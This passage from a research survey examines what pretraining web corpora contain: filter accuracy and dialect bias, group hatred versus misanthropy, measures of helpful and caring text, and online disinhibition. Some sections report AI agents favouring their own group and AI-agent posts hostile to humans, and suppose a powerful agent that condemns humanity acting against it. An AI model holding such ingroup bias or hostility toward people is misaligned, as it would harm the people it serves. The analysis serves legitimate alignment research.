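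The filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of the remaining documents. The dialect classifier was trained on tweets, so it may have misclassified some informal pages. Dodge and colleagues advise developers not to filter web text with word lists.

Many later developers block web addresses instead. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, combined with a score for suspicious words in the address. Others use UT1, a collection of lists that schools use to control internet access. Its adult section has about 3.7 million entries, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). Mendu and colleagues write that FineWeb's developers filtered by keyword, but Arnett, Jones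 and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, list FineWeb among the corpora filtered by address. They add that address filtering may work against pornography but does not directly address other offensive text. Consistent with this, Mendu and colleagues found less than half as much harmful sexual content in FineWeb as in Common Crawl, but no less hate.

Quality filters don't remove much hate either. Luccioni and Viviano ranked their pages with the Wikipedia-based filter and compared the best third with the whole sample. The share of pages with ten or more sexual terms was 0.73% in the whole sample and 0.08% in the best third. The share HateSonar flagged as hateful fell only from 4.02% to 3.47%, and the share Delimit flagged rose from 5.24% to 5.77%.

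Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters, including two quality filters, on five samples of about 103,000 documents each from the August 2024 crawl. The quality filter trained to recognise text like Wikipedia's kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. (The 90.5% is from the paper's table; its text gives 93.5%.) The one trained on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. The share of flagged sentences in the text therefore rose by about 6% in relative terms with the first filter and 26% with the second. Some of those sentences were probably harmless, because encyclopedic writing covers war and slavery.

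The other five filters, two word lists and three toxicity classifiers, often flagged different sentences as harmful. Perspective, with a strict threshold of 0.8, flagged 459 sentences. The classifier used to clean Dolma, the corpus for an earlier Olmo model, flagged 2,649, and a program called profanity-check flagged only 36% of those. A corpus cleaned with one classifier can therefore still contain text that another would flag as toxic.

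Stranisci and Hardmeier matched names in the text to a database of 10.8 million people to see whose presence the filters reduced. About two thirds of the mentions were of Western men. C4's word list removed the sentences containing 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. The other word list and the classifiers also affected women most, though with Perspective the difference was tiny. The occupation these filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor, so part of the gap comes from removing pornography. The quality filters had the opposite effect and removed more mentions of men. The analysis does not cover women who are not in the database.

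Stranisci and Hardmeier also read 55 technical reports on language models to see how developers had filtered harmful text. They found no mention of such a filter in several of the newer reports, including those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, and most developers did not release the code needed to repeat their filtering. The audits cover public corpora, and the private corpora used to train the leading commercial models could contain more hostile text or less.

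### Other languages and older books

All these figures are for English. Filters in other languages can be just as imprecise. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes blocking every site on the UT1 lists, every site where forbidden expressions appeared on too many pages, and all of 5channel, a large anonymous message board. The developers set the thresholds to catch as many harmful sites as possible and acknowledge that this also blocked many harmless ones.

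Arnett and colleagues studied 2 million samples of text from outside the web, taken from public-domain collections in nine languages, mostly books and newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries. They used Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, to score each sample from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of prejudice: by race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. A neutral mention of a stereotype or a violent act scored 0. Open promotion of hatred or of one group's superiority scored 3, as did a call for violence.

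Across the 13 collections, between 0% and 3% of texts received a score of 3. For each kind of prejudice, generally fewer than 5% scored above 0. Scores for violence were higher, partly because every model Arnett and colleagues tried was highly sensitive to any description of a violent event. The 3% figure is ten times the share of pages promoting hate or violence in C4, but the two studies used different labellers, definitions and lengths of text, so comparing them doesn't show that old books are more hateful than the web. The team checked the labels against only 15 passages annotated by people.

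Classifiers trained on web text were unreliable. The classifier the team tested gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army". Word lists were also unreliable. For example, in one collection of old newspapers, "bitch" always meant a female dog or some other animal.

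## Hostility toward groups and hostility toward humanity

Audits of hateful text mostly look for attacks on particular groups, such as racial or religious groups. An AI system belongs to none of these groups, so a text's attitude toward humans in general may matter more for how the system would treat people. Counts of hateful text don't measure that attitude, and it is unclear how far hostility toward a group implies hostility toward humanity.

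### Four targets

A writer can be hostile to an individual, a group, an opponent of the writer's own group, or humanity. A tenant who hopes his landlord goes bankrupt is hostile to an individual. Someone who calls immigrants parasites is hostile to every member of a group, regardless of what each has done. A soldier who curses the enemy in his diary is hostile to his side's opponent, and his hostility may end with the war. Someone who writes "The planet would be better off without us" is judging all of humanity, including themselves.

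One sentence can express hostility toward both a person and a group, as when a tenant uses an ethnic slur for his landlord. Unlike hostility toward humanity, hostility toward a landlord, an immigrant group or an enemy army leaves out most people, and the writer often claims to be defending others.

### Dehumanizing language

Dehumanizing language denies people human qualities or moral standing. In 2006, the psychologist Nick Haslam described two forms of it, likening people to animals and likening them to machines. Roughly, the first denies them reason and self-control, and the second denies them warmth and feeling.

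In *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization*, Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) draw on Haslam and other psychologists to choose four components of dehumanization that a computer can look for: extremely negative evaluations of a group; denial that its members can feel, think or act for themselves; moral disgust; and comparisons with vermin. Propagandists compared Jews in Nazi Germany and Tutsis in Rwanda to vermin.

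The team measured negative evaluation in three ways. The simplest method averages the valence of the words in all paragraphs that mention the group, using a dictionary that rates 20,000 words from 0 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant). But a sentence such as "A violently attacked B" scores low even if the writer sympathises with B. The second method uses a dictionary of 900 verbs that rates the attitude each verb implies toward its subject and its object. "Attack", for example, is rated −0.6 toward the attacker and 0.23 toward the victim. This method doesn't work when the group's name is neither the subject nor the object of a listed verb. The third method represents each word as a list of numbers based on the contexts in which it appears, then checks the valence of the words whose lists are closest to the one for the group's name.

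Mendelsohn and colleagues applied their measures to *New York Times* coverage of LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015. The descriptions became more humanizing over time, but "homosexual" developed much stronger dehumanizing associations than "gay". Some of that difference may come from the people the newspaper quoted, because by 2013 it used "homosexual" only to refer to sexual activity or clinical orientation, or when quoting or paraphrasing someone.

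Later work uses trained classifiers. *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (2024) contains 565,304 paragraphs from film subtitles and from web forums in Common Crawl. On labelled examples, a simple method based on keywords and average valence found 75% of the dehumanizing paragraphs, but only 24% of the paragraphs it flagged were dehumanizing. A neural classifier found 55%, and 65% of the paragraphs it flagged were dehumanizing. Across the whole collection, the simple method flagged 10.6% of paragraphs and the classifier flagged 8.0%. These figures are not estimates for the web, because the collection draws on selected forums and both methods make many errors.

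*xList-Hate* (2026) breaks the judgment of whether a text is hateful into ten questions, including whether the text dehumanizes its target and whether the speaker endorses the hatred. In one example, a post that calls Muslims "disgusting" counts as vilifying them and as expressing hatred the speaker endorses. A sentence that explains what a slur means counts as containing the slur, but not as dehumanizing or hateful in intent. Separate questions distinguish depiction from endorsement much better than a single toxicity score does.

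### From one group to all humans

Hatred of one group usually goes with loyalty to another. Racist pamphleteers typically say they are defending their own people, and may praise those people's courage and decency at length, so their pamphlets express goodwill toward humans as well as ill will. Even the dehumanizing language depends on a high regard for humans, since calling people vermin is an insult only if humans are worth more than vermin. A model trained on a corpus containing a lot of group hatred could therefore still learn that human beings matter.

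The opposite argument is that a language model, unlike some human readers of the pamphlet, does not belong to the people the pamphlet defends. A model also learns from pamphlets on opposing sides, so most large groups are praised in some texts and abused in others. These texts share the rule that insiders deserve more care than outsiders. Mendelsohn and colleagues quote the psychologist Susan Opotow, who described dehumanized people as being outside the boundary within which moral rules apply. A model might learn from the pamphlets to draw such a boundary and then place itself inside and humans outside, even though the pamphlets' writers never devalued humans as a whole.

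The disagreement is about what a model generalises from hatred of particular groups. If it learns that humans matter but some writers wrongly exclude certain people, the damage is mostly limited to the groups those writers attack. It could instead learn that outsiders matter less, and then the damage depends on whom it treats as outsiders. Web text favours a human point of view, because "we" on a web page nearly always means some group of people, and a model that continues the page writes as one of them.

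### "We are" and "They are"

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models have learned to favour insiders. The researchers had each of 77 models produce 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are", and used a classifier to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative. A model shows *ingroup solidarity* if its "We are" sentences are more often positive than its "They are" sentences, and *outgroup hostility* if its "They are" sentences are more often negative than its "We are" sentences. The researchers adjusted for sentence length and variety of vocabulary and expressed both measures as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

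The team gave 56 of the models, mostly base models, only the two opening words. Of these, 52 showed ingroup solidarity and 50 showed outgroup hostility. For comparison, the team took sentences with the same openings from C4, The Pile, OpenWebText and a set of Common Crawl pages from late 2022.

| Source of the sentences | Ingroup solidarity (odds ratio) | Outgroup hostility (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
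| Four pretraining corpora | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| 56 models given only the opening words | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| The same models after training on partisan tweets | 4.61 | 6.50 |
| Chatbots' replies in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users' messages in those conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |

An odds ratio of 1.93 is a moderate difference. If 30% of a model's "They are" sentences were positive, about 45% of its "We are" sentences would be. Ingroup solidarity did not differ statistically from the average for the corpora in 44 of the 56 models, and outgroup hostility did not in 42. Post-trained models generally showed less of both. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025) reports a similar pattern in ten Chinese models, with the base models writing particularly negative sentences about outsiders. In the published version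 (2026), post-training often narrowed the gap in sentiment, but the gap in toxicity tended to persist.

The similarity between models and corpora suggests that the models learned the bias from their training text. Savcisens (2025) takes the same view in *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*. Hu and colleagues tested this by changing the text. They could not afford to pretrain models from scratch, so they continued training existing ones on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats, which produced the large increases in the table. Then they trained the smallest GPT-2 model on seven versions of the tweets: the full set, and six versions without either half or all of the positive sentences about "us", the negative sentences about "them", or both.

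Removing half of these sentences made little difference. Removing all of either kind reduced the bias further, and removing both kinds brought it down to about the level of the original GPT-2 or lower and almost eliminated ingroup solidarity. The training text clearly affected the result, but not in proportion to the number of biased sentences. The experiment used one very small model and a short period of extra training, so the result may not hold for pretraining a large model.

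The sentiment labels are also a crude measure of hostility. "They are seriously ill" is negative but may express sympathy. Many "We are" sentences on the web are probably companies introducing themselves, and one generated example, about "a group of talented young people", reads like an advertisement. Ten other ways of classifying sentiment gave broadly similar results, but with any measure of sentiment, bad news about people can be mistaken for ill will toward them. Hu and colleagues present the method as a rough probe of a model's overall tendency and advise against using it to judge single sentences.

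The results fit both arguments about group hatred. Loyalty and hostility appear together in the corpora, as the reassuring argument assumes, and models reproduce the combination even when the prompt names no group, as the worrying argument assumes. After the extra training, the hostility was still aimed at people. The Republican version of GPT-2 wrote about "evil Democrats", and the Democratic version called some unnamed people "just as despicable as Trump supporters". But sentences about an unspecified "they" cannot show whether either version had also become colder toward people in general.

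In a more direct test, *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents dividing points between two arbitrary groups favoured their own group, but not when they were told that the other group was human. This is evidence against the idea that models treat humans as just another outgroup, but it is limited, partly because the exception for humans could come from post-training. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) also notes that published experiments of this kind let agents allocate points without giving anything up themselves, so fairness toward humans required no sacrifice.

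### Misanthropy

Dictionaries define misanthropy as hatred of humankind, but recent philosophers have mostly moved away from that definition. Kidd (2021), in *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*, calls it "systematic condemnation of the moral character of humankind as it has come to be". He builds on David E. Cooper's *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018), which treats misanthropy as a critical judgment of human life as it has developed, on the grounds that many kinds of failings run through it. According to Daily Philosophy's *Misanthropes*, later writers accepted Cooper's account, although some still defend the older view that misanthropy is a form of hatred.

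A misanthrope must claim that human failings are found almost everywhere and are built into the way people live. A list of human crimes does not establish this, because a critic can blame the crimes on a few monstrous people or on exceptional conditions such as civil war. So a history of a massacre is not misanthropic unless the writer draws that general conclusion.

Misanthropy is a negative judgment of humanity as a whole, and a misanthrope can still love particular people. Jonathan Swift wrote that he hated "that animal called man" but heartily loved "John, Peter, Thomas, and so forth".

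Kidd describes four ways of living with the verdict, the first two of which he takes from Kant. The Enemy of Mankind hates people and is the only one of the four who wants to harm them or see them harmed. The Fugitive withdraws from human society. Kidd adds the Activist, who tries to reform humanity, and the Quietist, who lives modestly within a world he does not expect to improve. His example of an Activist is Confucius, who spent most of his career trying to restore the morals of his society.

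*Misanthropy and the Hatred of Humanity* (Kidd, 2020) discusses Judith Shklar's fear that hatred of human vices can grow into contempt for everyone and then into "projects of violence". Kidd replies that many misanthropes have other commitments that restrain them, such as a belief in human dignity, and that condemning humanity doesn't justify violence against any individual. The second reply is reassuring about a person, who can usually harm only individuals, but much less so about an agent with enough power to act against humanity as a whole, because such an agent might think that condemning humanity justifies doing so.

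### Hard cases

"Humans are a plague" applies a dehumanizing metaphor to everyone. It condemns humanity and, because people try to get rid of plagues, hints that humans should be got rid of too. But a writer may use it as an exaggeration in an article about saving forests for future generations. The sentence alone shows at most a negative view of humanity, and a reader needs the surrounding text to know whether the writer wants people gone.

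The Christian doctrine of the fall holds that original sin has corrupted everyone. Kidd distinguishes theories of human nature from judgments of how people now live, so merely stating the doctrine is not misanthropy by his definition, but a sermon that also condemns the present state of humankind would be. The preacher usually includes himself among the sinners and hopes for their salvation rather than wishing them harm. A classifier that looks for harsh descriptions of humanity could still flag many sermons.

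Kidd observes in *How to maintain your hope in humanity* that environmental writers often blame the climate crisis on human greed and short-termism. Many of these writers are what he calls Activists. He cites an activist who describes Extinction Rebellion's aim as transforming civilisation in time to prevent its collapse. The criticism is severe, but the goal would benefit people. Some environmental texts, however, welcome human extinction.

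Antinatalism, the view that people should not have children, is harder to classify. Cooper distinguishes the misanthrope, who condemns human failings, from the pessimist, who thinks suffering and frustration make happiness impossible. An antinatalist can be a pessimist who wants to spare future people from suffering. David Benatar, the best-known antinatalist, also describes himself as a misanthrope because of the harm people do to one another. Either kind of antinatalist may want humanity to die out without wanting anyone to be harmed. An audit that recorded only ill will would miss this preference, even though a model might learn from it that a world without people is better.

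"I hate people" is often a joke or a complaint after a bad day. In *Philosophical Misanthropy* (2020), Kidd accepts that condemning humankind sometimes only expresses frustration. But to illustrate "Enemies" who wait for harm to come to humanity, he uses a post from a Reddit forum for misanthropes that asks where a giant meteor is when you need one, which reads more like a joke. The same words could be sincere on another forum, and a model learns from them either way, so an audit would need a category for jokes and exaggerations.

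### Counting attitudes toward humanity

No published audit of a pretraining corpus appears to have counted attitudes toward humanity as a whole, and the usual methods are poorly suited to counting them. *Analyzing the Targets of Hate in Online Social Media* (2016) describes searching posts for "I hate" followed by a term from a list of offensive names for groups. "I hate humanity" does not match, because "humanity" is not on such a list. The first question in *xList-Hate* is whether a text targets a group such as a religion or ethnicity. For "humans are a plague", the answer would presumably be no, despite the dehumanizing metaphor.

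Mendu and colleagues' category for promoting hate or violence probably covers pages that call for killing everyone as well as racist pages. If so, open calls to harm humanity make up at most a few pages in a thousand, and probably far fewer. This limit does not apply to calmly worded condemnation of humankind or arguments that it should die out, because these could fall outside the category.

The closest thing to a count of hostility toward humanity comes from text written by AI agents. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) covers a social network whose members are language models. Their posts about humans contained less joy and more anger, disgust and fear than their posts in general, but also more optimism. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to score the stance of each post about humans as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), and averaged the scores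 for each agent. The averages clustered near −1 and 1, which suggests that many agents consistently took one side. Some of the clustering may be an artefact, because an agent with only one post about humans can only average −1, 0 or 1. The result doesn't measure how often people condemn humanity on the web, but researchers could apply the same scoring to a sample of web pages.

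## How much of the text is helpful, cooperative or kind

Only a few web pages in a thousand promote hatred or violence, but the rest include pages such as bus timetables and privacy policies, which express no attitude toward people. Researchers therefore have to measure prosocial text directly, and few have. The best available figures come from studies that sort pages by format, which suggest that instructions and reference material make up roughly a tenth of the tokens in a web corpus. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the text expresses care.

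### Care, cooperation and instruction

Prosocial text includes three things that often occur separately.

Caring text expresses concern for someone's welfare. Examples include letters of condolence and appeals for better prison conditions. Readers can recognise this concern from the wording, whether or not the text helped anyone.

Cooperative text records people working on something together, even if they are not warm or polite to each other. Examples are question-and-answer threads, programmers' discussions of bugs in free software, and the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors settle an article's wording.

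Instructional text, such as manuals, dictionaries, first-aid guides and lecture notes, is meant to help its reader do or understand something. It counts as prosocial for that reason, even though most of it never mentions the reader's welfare and its author may have written it only for the salary.

A thread where strangers tell a worried new father how to settle a crying baby belongs to all three kinds. A dictionary entry is only instructional, and a prayer for earthquake victims is usually only caring.

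### Four test cases

A recipe is usually just instructional. It helps the reader make a meal, though it would be odd to call a list of quantities kind. The writer may earn money from advertisements around the recipe, but this matters little. Readers don't come back after a recipe fails, so the writer's interests mostly match theirs.

A seller's interests only partly match a buyer's. A product page for a coat gives measurements and washing instructions, which help the buyer, but the seller won't mention that a rival sells the same coat for less. An auditor who labels whole pages has to choose one label, and it is safer to count product pages as commerce and leave them out of the prosocial total.

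A scam message that begins "Dear friend, I am worried about your savings" expresses care, but its function is to rob the reader. An auditor who recorded only what the words express would count it as kind, so expression and function need separate labels.

Propaganda can express kindness toward its own side. A nationalist newsletter might run a winter coat collection for poor veterans while blaming a minority for the veterans' poverty. The concern for the veterans may be sincere, and the collection is real cooperation, but the newsletter is also hostile. If an auditor added a point for kindness and subtracted one for hatred, the newsletter would score zero, the same as a bus timetable. The auditor therefore has to record the targets of both the care and the hostility.

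### What kinds of page a corpus contains

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown. It covers 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, already cleaned with simple rules and deduplicated, and assigns each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The topic is what a page is about. The format covers its style, purpose and origin, so it comes closer to the function of the text. Llama models labeled a sample of pages, and a much smaller classifier, trained to imitate those labels, then labeled the whole corpus.

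A page's topic is a poor guide to its purpose, since a page about health can be a research paper, an advertisement or a request for advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that one label does not help predict the other, topic and format scored about 0.10. When an algorithm grouped pages by similarity, without predefined categories, the groups matched the topics moderately well (0.46) and the formats poorly (0.13). An auditor using automatic grouping would therefore find pages about medicine or cars more easily than pages that teach.

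The next table gives the share of tokens in some of the formats. The last two columns give the shares in the text that remained after the team applied two quality filters. The FineWeb developers built one filter, FineWeb-Edu, to select pages of educational value. The other, the DCLM filter, favours simple explanations.

| Format | Whole corpus | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
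| Tutorials, including recipes | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Reference and other neutral factual articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Software documentation, FAQs and customer support | 1.8% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| News articles and organisations' announcements | 12.4% | 9.3% | 4.5% |
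| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |

The first three rows are the most clearly instructional and together make up 9.0% of the corpus. Adding academic writing, which informs readers but mostly addresses specialists, raises the figure to 11.7%. Product pages alone make up a similar share.

The true instructional share could be higher, because personal blogs are the largest format and many must contain advice on gardening, illness or raising children. Each page can have only one format, so a blog post that is half diary and half advice counts entirely as one or the other. But some of the tutorials may be useless pages written to attract search traffic.

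Cooperation is harder to find in these figures. Question-and-answer forums are the clearest example of it, with 0.8% of tokens. Comment sections and discussion forums have ten times as many, but the same label covers threads of insults under news articles and threads in which neighbours organise help after a flood. Wettig and colleagues have no separate category for programmers' discussions or collaborative editing.

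Format labels are even less informative about care. One page in the dataset *FormatAnnotations Llama 3.1 8B* is a post in the voice of a pet dog about the family's first walk of the year. The model labelled it a personal blog with a probability of 96%, which is surely correct. The label doesn't record that the post is affectionate, and it would have been the same if the post had been full of complaints about the neighbours.

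### How reliable the format labels are

The large Llama model was at least 75% confident of the format of 79% of the pages in a test set. On those easier pages, the small classifier agreed with it 91.8% of the time on average, and 80.5% for the format with the least agreement. The large model's own answers changed on about 3% of these pages when the researchers shuffled the order of the categories and examples in its prompt. Such errors hardly affect the share of personal blogs, but they could matter a good deal for question-and-answer forums, since mislabelling 1% of the corpus as forums would more than double their share.

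People also disagree about such labels. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, describes a corpus of 23.6 billion pages labeled for subject, format, difficulty and quality. The company had six people label 1,150 documents, with three people working on each half. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Averaged over four kinds of label, including format, the pairs of people scored between 0.38 and 0.54. Each of the six agreed more with two language models than with the other people, and the two models scored 0.81 with each other.

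Essential AI took this as a reason to use language models as its standard. The models may well have made fewer careless mistakes than tired annotators. But models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that their labels are right. Labels for kindness would presumably be even less consistent, because it is easier to judge whether a text is a tutorial than whether its writer cares about anyone.

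### Pages and tokens

The table shows shares of tokens. Shares of pages would be different because formats differ in length. The corpus has about three times as many tokens of product pages as of tutorials. If the average tutorial had 1,000 tokens and the average product page 300 (both invented figures), the corpus would have about eleven times as many product pages as tutorials. Anyone could work out the real shares by page from published labels such as those in *FormatAnnotations Llama 3.1 8B*.

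Essential AI reports the size of some selections in both units, which shows how large the difference can be. The percentages here are calculated from its totals.

| Selection from Essential-Web | Share of pages | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research, reference and question-and-answer pages | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Pages that explain or discuss programming | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Pages in both selections also had to meet standards for reasoning and correctness, so the selections do not cover all the medical or programming text in the corpus. The medical pages average about 1,800 tokens and the programming pages about 3,400, compared with about 1,000 for the whole corpus. Careful explanation may therefore make up a larger share of the training tokens than of the pages. Recipes and short lists of questions could easily make up a smaller share.

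### What educational filters keep

Quality filters considerably change the balance of formats. Wettig and colleagues used each filter to keep the best-scoring 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised the instructional share from 9.0% to 24.6%, and the DCLM filter raised it to 14.8%. Most of the FineWeb-Edu increase came from reference articles, which are neutral in style by definition, so the filtered text was more useful but not necessarily warmer.

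The FineWeb-Edu filter raised the share of instructional text from 9.0% to 24.6%, but it discarded well over half of that text, reducing it from about 18 billion tokens to about 7.4 billion. The share rose because the filter discarded an even larger proportion of other formats, including about 95% of the text on product pages and 92% of the text in comment sections.

The FineWeb-Edu filter also removed some of the most personal writing. Social life, one of the 24 topics, covers family, friends, relationships and community. Its share fell from 4.8% to 1.3%, while religion rose from 4.8% to 8.1%. The DCLM filter left social life almost unchanged at 4.4% and increased the share of discussion threads. If people express care mostly when writing about their own lives, filtering for educational value could leave a corpus with more help and less affection. Nobody has checked this by labelling care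 before and after filtering. Social life also includes quarrels and divorces, so a smaller share of it doesn't necessarily mean less affection.

Wettig and colleagues also looked for the mix of formats that would most improve scores on two benchmarks: MMLU, a set of exam questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They trained 512 very small models on different mixes and used the results to predict the best one. The predicted mix contained 20.3% tutorials, more than five times their share in the corpus, and less than half the original share of product pages. When the mix was chosen for HellaSwag alone, it also had more text about social life. Developers who want better scores therefore have a reason to favour instructional text, whether or not they value kindness, but the effect on caring text depends on which benchmark they choose.

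### Positive words

Other research suggests that ordinary language is positive on the whole. In 1969, Boucher and Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, that people everywhere tend to use pleasant words. Early tests on isolated words gave conflicting results. In *Positivity of the English language*, Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2011) had people rate more than 10,000 of the most common English words, drawn from four large collections of text, and found that the ratings clearly skewed positive.

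*Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (Dodds, Clark, Desu and colleagues, 2014) extended the work to 100,000 words from 24 collections in ten languages. It found a positive bias in all ten, and a word and its translation tended to receive similar ratings. The bias hardly depended on how often people use a word, which makes it unlikely that the pleasant words are mostly rare and the typical page is gloomy.

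But the raters judged individual words, and goodwill depends on how a writer uses them. Suppose one message reads "Congratulations, dear winner, your free gift is waiting" and another reads "I'm so sorry about your father's death, call me if the nights are bad." The first is probably a fraud and the second is kind, but averaging the word ratings would rank the first higher because nearly all of its words are pleasant, while the second contains "sorry", "death" and "bad".

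Positive words can also praise things other than people, such as a sunset or a vacuum cleaner. Advertising is full of them, and product pages have three times as many tokens as tutorials. In propaganda, words such as "glorious" and "pure" may describe the writer's own nation to degrade another. The positivity bias is therefore good evidence that human writing isn't mostly grim, but very weak evidence about how much of it is kind.

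### Attempts to classify prosocial language

A few projects have tried to detect prosocial language itself. *Conversations Gone Alright* (2021) is about measuring and predicting good outcomes in online conversations. It draws on psychological research into gratitude, self-disclosure and social support, and on earlier attempts to predict when a conversation will turn nasty. Treating kindness as an outcome makes sense for a forum, where later replies may show whether somebody felt helped. This approach would be hard to apply to most of a web corpus, because a recipe or a reference article has no replies.

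The main attributes in Jigsaw's Perspective API are all things that a moderator might want to remove. But according to the journalist Billy Perrigo, in *Google's Jigsaw expands Perspective API*, the company later added seven more, including nuance. Conversation AI, Jigsaw's public collection of code and data, also includes comments labelled for attributes that correlate with prosocial or antisocial outcomes.

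These tools were made for comments and measure qualities of good conversation, such as nuance, rather than kindness. A nuanced comment can be cold, or even make a careful case for expelling a minority. The comment "You can do this, we're all behind you" is kind but has no nuance. An auditor could use the scores to look for constructive discussion in the 8.3% of text that comes from comment sections and forums, but the tools would need testing before anyone applied them to blogs, sermons or charity appeals.

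### Why hostility has better tools

The difference in tools has a commercial explanation. Google's *When computers learn to swear*, which announced the launch of Perspective, describes news sites that wanted readers to comment but found that sorting out the abuse took too much money and labour. Many closed their comment sections. Publishers were willing to pay for tools that reduced abuse, but had no similar reason to pay for tools that detected kindness. A decade of work on toxicity followed, with labelled datasets, competitions and criticism of the results, while research on kindness has had nothing comparable.

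Newer tools for labelling training text have the same gap. *propella-1* (2026) describes a model that can give a page several content types at once, such as instructional and creative, which would solve the problem of classifying a blog post that is half diary and half advice. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which introduces a corpus of German academic web pages, lists the 18 properties that the model records. They include educational value, commercial bias and content safety, but nothing for care or cooperation. Labelling that entire collection took only about 2,000 hours on a single type of high-end processor, so computing time is hardly the obstacle. A developer could add a question about care fairly easily, but it would be harder to write a definition that handles scams and propaganda and then test the model's answers against those of careful human readers.

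Without such labels, it is hard to tell kind text from neutral text. A toxicity scale runs only from abusive to not abusive, so a bus timetable and a letter of condolence may both score close to zero. In the corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled, product pages, lists of links and contents, tables of data, legal notices and incomplete pages make up 23% of the tokens. Most of that text would pass a toxicity filter, but hardly any of it expresses an attitude toward people.

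The web can't be called thirty times more kind than hateful on the grounds that 9% of tokens are instructional and 0.3% of pages in C4 promote hatred or violence. The two figures come from different corpora and count different units, and the first describes what pages are for while the second describes what they promote. Instructional text could be compared more fairly with text that could harm or mislead readers, such as scams, manipulative advertising and dangerous advice. Spam and advertisements, at 2.2% of tokens, cover only part of that. Expressed hatred could be compared with expressed care, but there is no usable figure for care.

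## Whether the web makes people look more hostile than they are

Counts of hostile and helpful pages describe text, but readers easily take them as evidence about people. A corpus could make people look worse than they are if they behave worse online than in person, or if hostile people write more of the text. Research on both possibilities, mostly on social media, offers little evidence that going online makes peaceful people hostile. It also shows that a small, very active minority write much of what everyone else reads, though most of what they write is harmless.

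### Online disinhibition

*The Online Disinhibition Effect* (Suler, 2004) is the best-known account of why people might behave differently online. Suler describes six causes that can reinforce one another. Anonymous writers can keep what they post separate from the rest of their lives, so they feel less responsible for it. Even people who know each other's names usually can't see each other, so they miss the frown or sigh that would stop them in conversation. Replies are often delayed, which lets someone post a cruel remark and leave before anyone answers.

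Two of the causes involve imagination. Readers have to imagine the other person's voice and character, and an argument can start to feel as if it were happening inside their own heads. Some people also treat online life as a game whose rules don't apply elsewhere. The last cause is that people online don't see the clothes, offices and body language that make them careful in front of someone with authority. In *The Online Disinhibition Effect, 20 Years Later*, Suler (2016) says he has since extended the list to eight.

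The same conditions can make people kinder. They may confide in strangers or go out of their way to help them, which Suler calls benign disinhibition. Disinhibition could therefore add both hostile and caring text to the web, and the theory does not predict which it adds more of. Suler also rejects the idea that people reveal their true selves online. If a man is calm at work and abusive in a forum, both are sides of him, so his posts are real but incomplete evidence about him. Suler's paper is theoretical and reports no measurements of how much people change.

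### The same people offline

Bor and Petersen (2021), in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, tested such explanations in eight studies with 8,434 participants in the United States and Denmark. They considered whether online settings change people's behaviour, attract hostile people, or make discussions seem more hostile than they are.

In four surveys, people reported how often they had been hostile in political discussions, online and face to face. Three asked about behavior such as making comments that others could take as offensive or threatening. The fourth asked about cursing, mocking opponents and bullying. In the table, 0 means "never" and 1 means "several times a day".

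| Survey | Respondents | Average hostility offline | Average hostility online | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first | 1,515 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| Denmark | 1,041 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| United States, second | 998 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| United States, third | 770 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.84 |

People reported being no more hostile online than offline, and those who reported being hostile in one setting usually reported it in the other. Yet they thought online discussions had a worse tone. On a scale where higher means more positive, Americans rated face-to-face political discussions at 0.49 and online ones at 0.35. Danes rated them 0.60 and 0.36, respectively.

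Bor and Petersen think online discussion seems more hostile partly because hostile people are more visible there. An insult in a public thread may reach thousands of people instead of the few who would hear it at a dinner table. Their appendix has some evidence for this. Danes reported seeing strangers insulted more online than offline (0.38 versus 0.17), but the difference was smaller for insults aimed at themselves (0.15 versus 0.11). Americans showed the same pattern more weakly (0.34 versus 0.28 for strangers and 0.22 versus 0.20 for themselves). Bor and Petersen also found that people willing to take risks for status were more hostile both online and offline, and discussed politics more.

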